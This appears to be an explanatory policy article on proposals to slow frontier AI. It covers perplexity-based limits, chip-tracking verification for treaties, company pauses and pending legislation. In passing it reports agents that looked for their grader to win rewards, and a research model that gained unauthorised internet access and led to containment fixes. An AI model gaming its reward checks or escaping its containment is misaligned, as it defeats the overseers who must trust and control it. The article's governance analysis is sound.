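Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power because it would register many of the gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who notes that much of the recent acceleration comes from these gains.

But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, have similar scores, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from getting models to reason. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still built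 most of what they had by the end of 2025.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on better measures, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company near the limit could, for example, change its training data so that its model did slightly worse on the test text but no worse at writing code. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could increase the danger, since agents that learn to chase rewards may learn to cheat for them, as the Hugging Face agents did when they looked for the grader.

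Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies test on different texts, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will accompany larger gains in ability, so a limit there would have to be extremely precise. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Embedded evaluators could help by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character. This would remove the effect of differences in how companies divide text into tokens, but not the effect of training on similar text.

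The proposal is far from an agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named no first limit and no date, and Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits. Still, two leading rivals have published figures they used to guard as trade secrets, and both want a limit, though they disagree about how to measure it.

### What one country can check about another

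Amodei's comparison with missile treaties is partly helpful, because satellites can find large data centers just as they could count missile silos. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips use roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 120,000 American homes, and need large buildings and cooling equipment. But satellite photographs don't show what the chips are doing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell from ordinary service to customers, because the model spends most of its time during training producing answers. New algorithms, small experiments and stolen copies of a finished model are even harder to find.

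Inspectors would start with the chips. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them, so officials at a few factories could record almost every new chip and track it to its buyer. This concentration would also help enforce a treaty, because a country that expelled the inspectors could lose its supply of chips. That threat weakens as China learns to make better chips, which export controls encourage it to do.

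The chips themselves could provide more evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a technical report based on a workshop of specialists, examines chips that could report how much computation they had done, where they were and how they were connected, without revealing the model. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a signal, and the chip responds using a secret key that only it holds. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a thousandth of a second must be less than about 150 kilometers away. O'Gara and colleagues leave many practical questions open. One of the hardest is how to stop a government, which has years of physical access to its own chips, from taking some apart to extract the keys.

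*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible treaty built on such methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the ban would cover any new model trained with more than a twentieth as much computation. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Smaller owners could be exempt because 16 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about five years to reach the banned level. People could continue to use existing AI.

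The draft is much stricter than anything Amodei or Altman has proposed, since it would halt progress at the frontier instead of pacing it. A halt is easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors only have to find out whether a large training run is happening. To enforce a speed limit on self-improvement, they would have to judge how much an AI system had contributed to its successor. Only people inside the company could do that, and China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work in their laboratories.

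Cheating is a serious problem for either kind of agreement, because a small counting error would miss many chips. If a country had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors found 95% of them, the missing 500,000 could in three months do more than 70 times the computation used to train GPT-4. Some chips are already unaccounted for. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, PBS News reported. But half a million H100s would need about 700 megawatts, and a country that cheated would have to hide the power supply and keep hundreds of engineers quiet. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret for longer than a cheating country would need to, but producing anthrax takes far less power.

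More efficient training is likely to weaken a treaty more over time than smuggling. Ho and colleagues, including Besiroglu and Erdil, who later founded Mechanize, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after a little over two years, a training run just under a treaty's limit could match one that would previously have needed ten times the computing power. The limit therefore has to keep falling, and inspectors have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, which would be the hardest part to enforce because a few people can do it with very little equipment. They thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will to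 do so did not exist.

Verification can therefore make a slowdown of some years more believable, especially while frontier training still needs enormous data centers. It is much less promising as a basis for a permanent ban.

### When development has stopped

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory announced that it would comply. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not. But there was no way to verify a pause, no government had prepared a law, and no company had promised to stop if another did. The failure shows that a request isn't enough to stop a race, but it is weak evidence about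 whether an agreement with inspections and penalties would work, because nobody tried one.

Two pauses at OpenAI show that a leading company can stop on its own, at least briefly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the second pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that they had made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. OpenAI evidently remained competitive. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models.

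OpenAI used the time to fix specific faults. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it reported that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This supports Il Foglio's suggestion that companies could handle escaping agents with certified containment, quick incident reports and full civil liability, without a global agreement on pace. The fixes don't address Amodei's other worry, that AI research will speed up until people no longer understand its results, and an eleven-day pause by one company does almost nothing to prevent that.

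The most forceful stop so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article from October calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing program disclaims any licensing requirement.

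So officials used existing law to take a leading company's best models off the market in the same year that its chief executive called substantial slowing untenable. They stopped people from using the models but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. The episode also shows why critics want limits on such power, since The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

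Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small piece of evidence that investors won't necessarily punish a company for slowing down. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay in his essay. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, such as his remark that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies.

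### Bills, declarations and talks

Members of Congress have responded with proposals that would do more than the White House Accord. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three of them as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further.

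| Proposal | What sets it apart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do unintentionally, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
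| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September 2026, not law |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and he thinks AI agents could do catastrophic damage sooner than that. Trump opposes robust regulation, so none of these bills would easily become law.

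The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. But some lawyers argue that these powers don't cover the testing that led to the July break-in, because of an exemption for research.

France led a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9. The signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web notes that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call gives little confidence that the most important competitors will hold back. On November 23 the UN secretary-general,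 António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year.

The United States and China have taken one modest step toward coordination. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would not limit AI development, but it could keep one government from mistaking an accident with the other's AI for an attack. As of early December, the two countries had announced no agreement on the pace of development.

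### Power, lost benefits and the lead

Any system able to enforce a slowdown will give somebody a great deal of power. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors would have to keep track of computers that a university department could afford. The American Conservative repeats the complaint that regulation favors established companies. Rules that apply only to the very largest developers would spare most newcomers, but only until training becomes cheap enough for small companies to build dangerous systems. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have a citizens' assembly representing the diversity of humanity make the decision instead of companies and national governments. That might make a limit more legitimate, but an assembly has no inspectors or courts, so it would need the same governments to carry out its decision.

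Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a slowdown that delays the most capable systems by a year or two would bring cures too late for some patients. A well-designed slowdown could reduce that harm by letting doctors and biologists keep using existing models and by exempting narrow medical systems. But if the cures depend on the delayed systems, some people will die who could otherwise have been cured.

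A slowdown can also fail if it only changes who is ahead. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't gain that much time just by giving up its whole lead. Either limits on chips would have to widen the gap considerably, or China would have to slow down too. China might slow down somewhat without an agreement, to the extent that its developers depend on copying American models.
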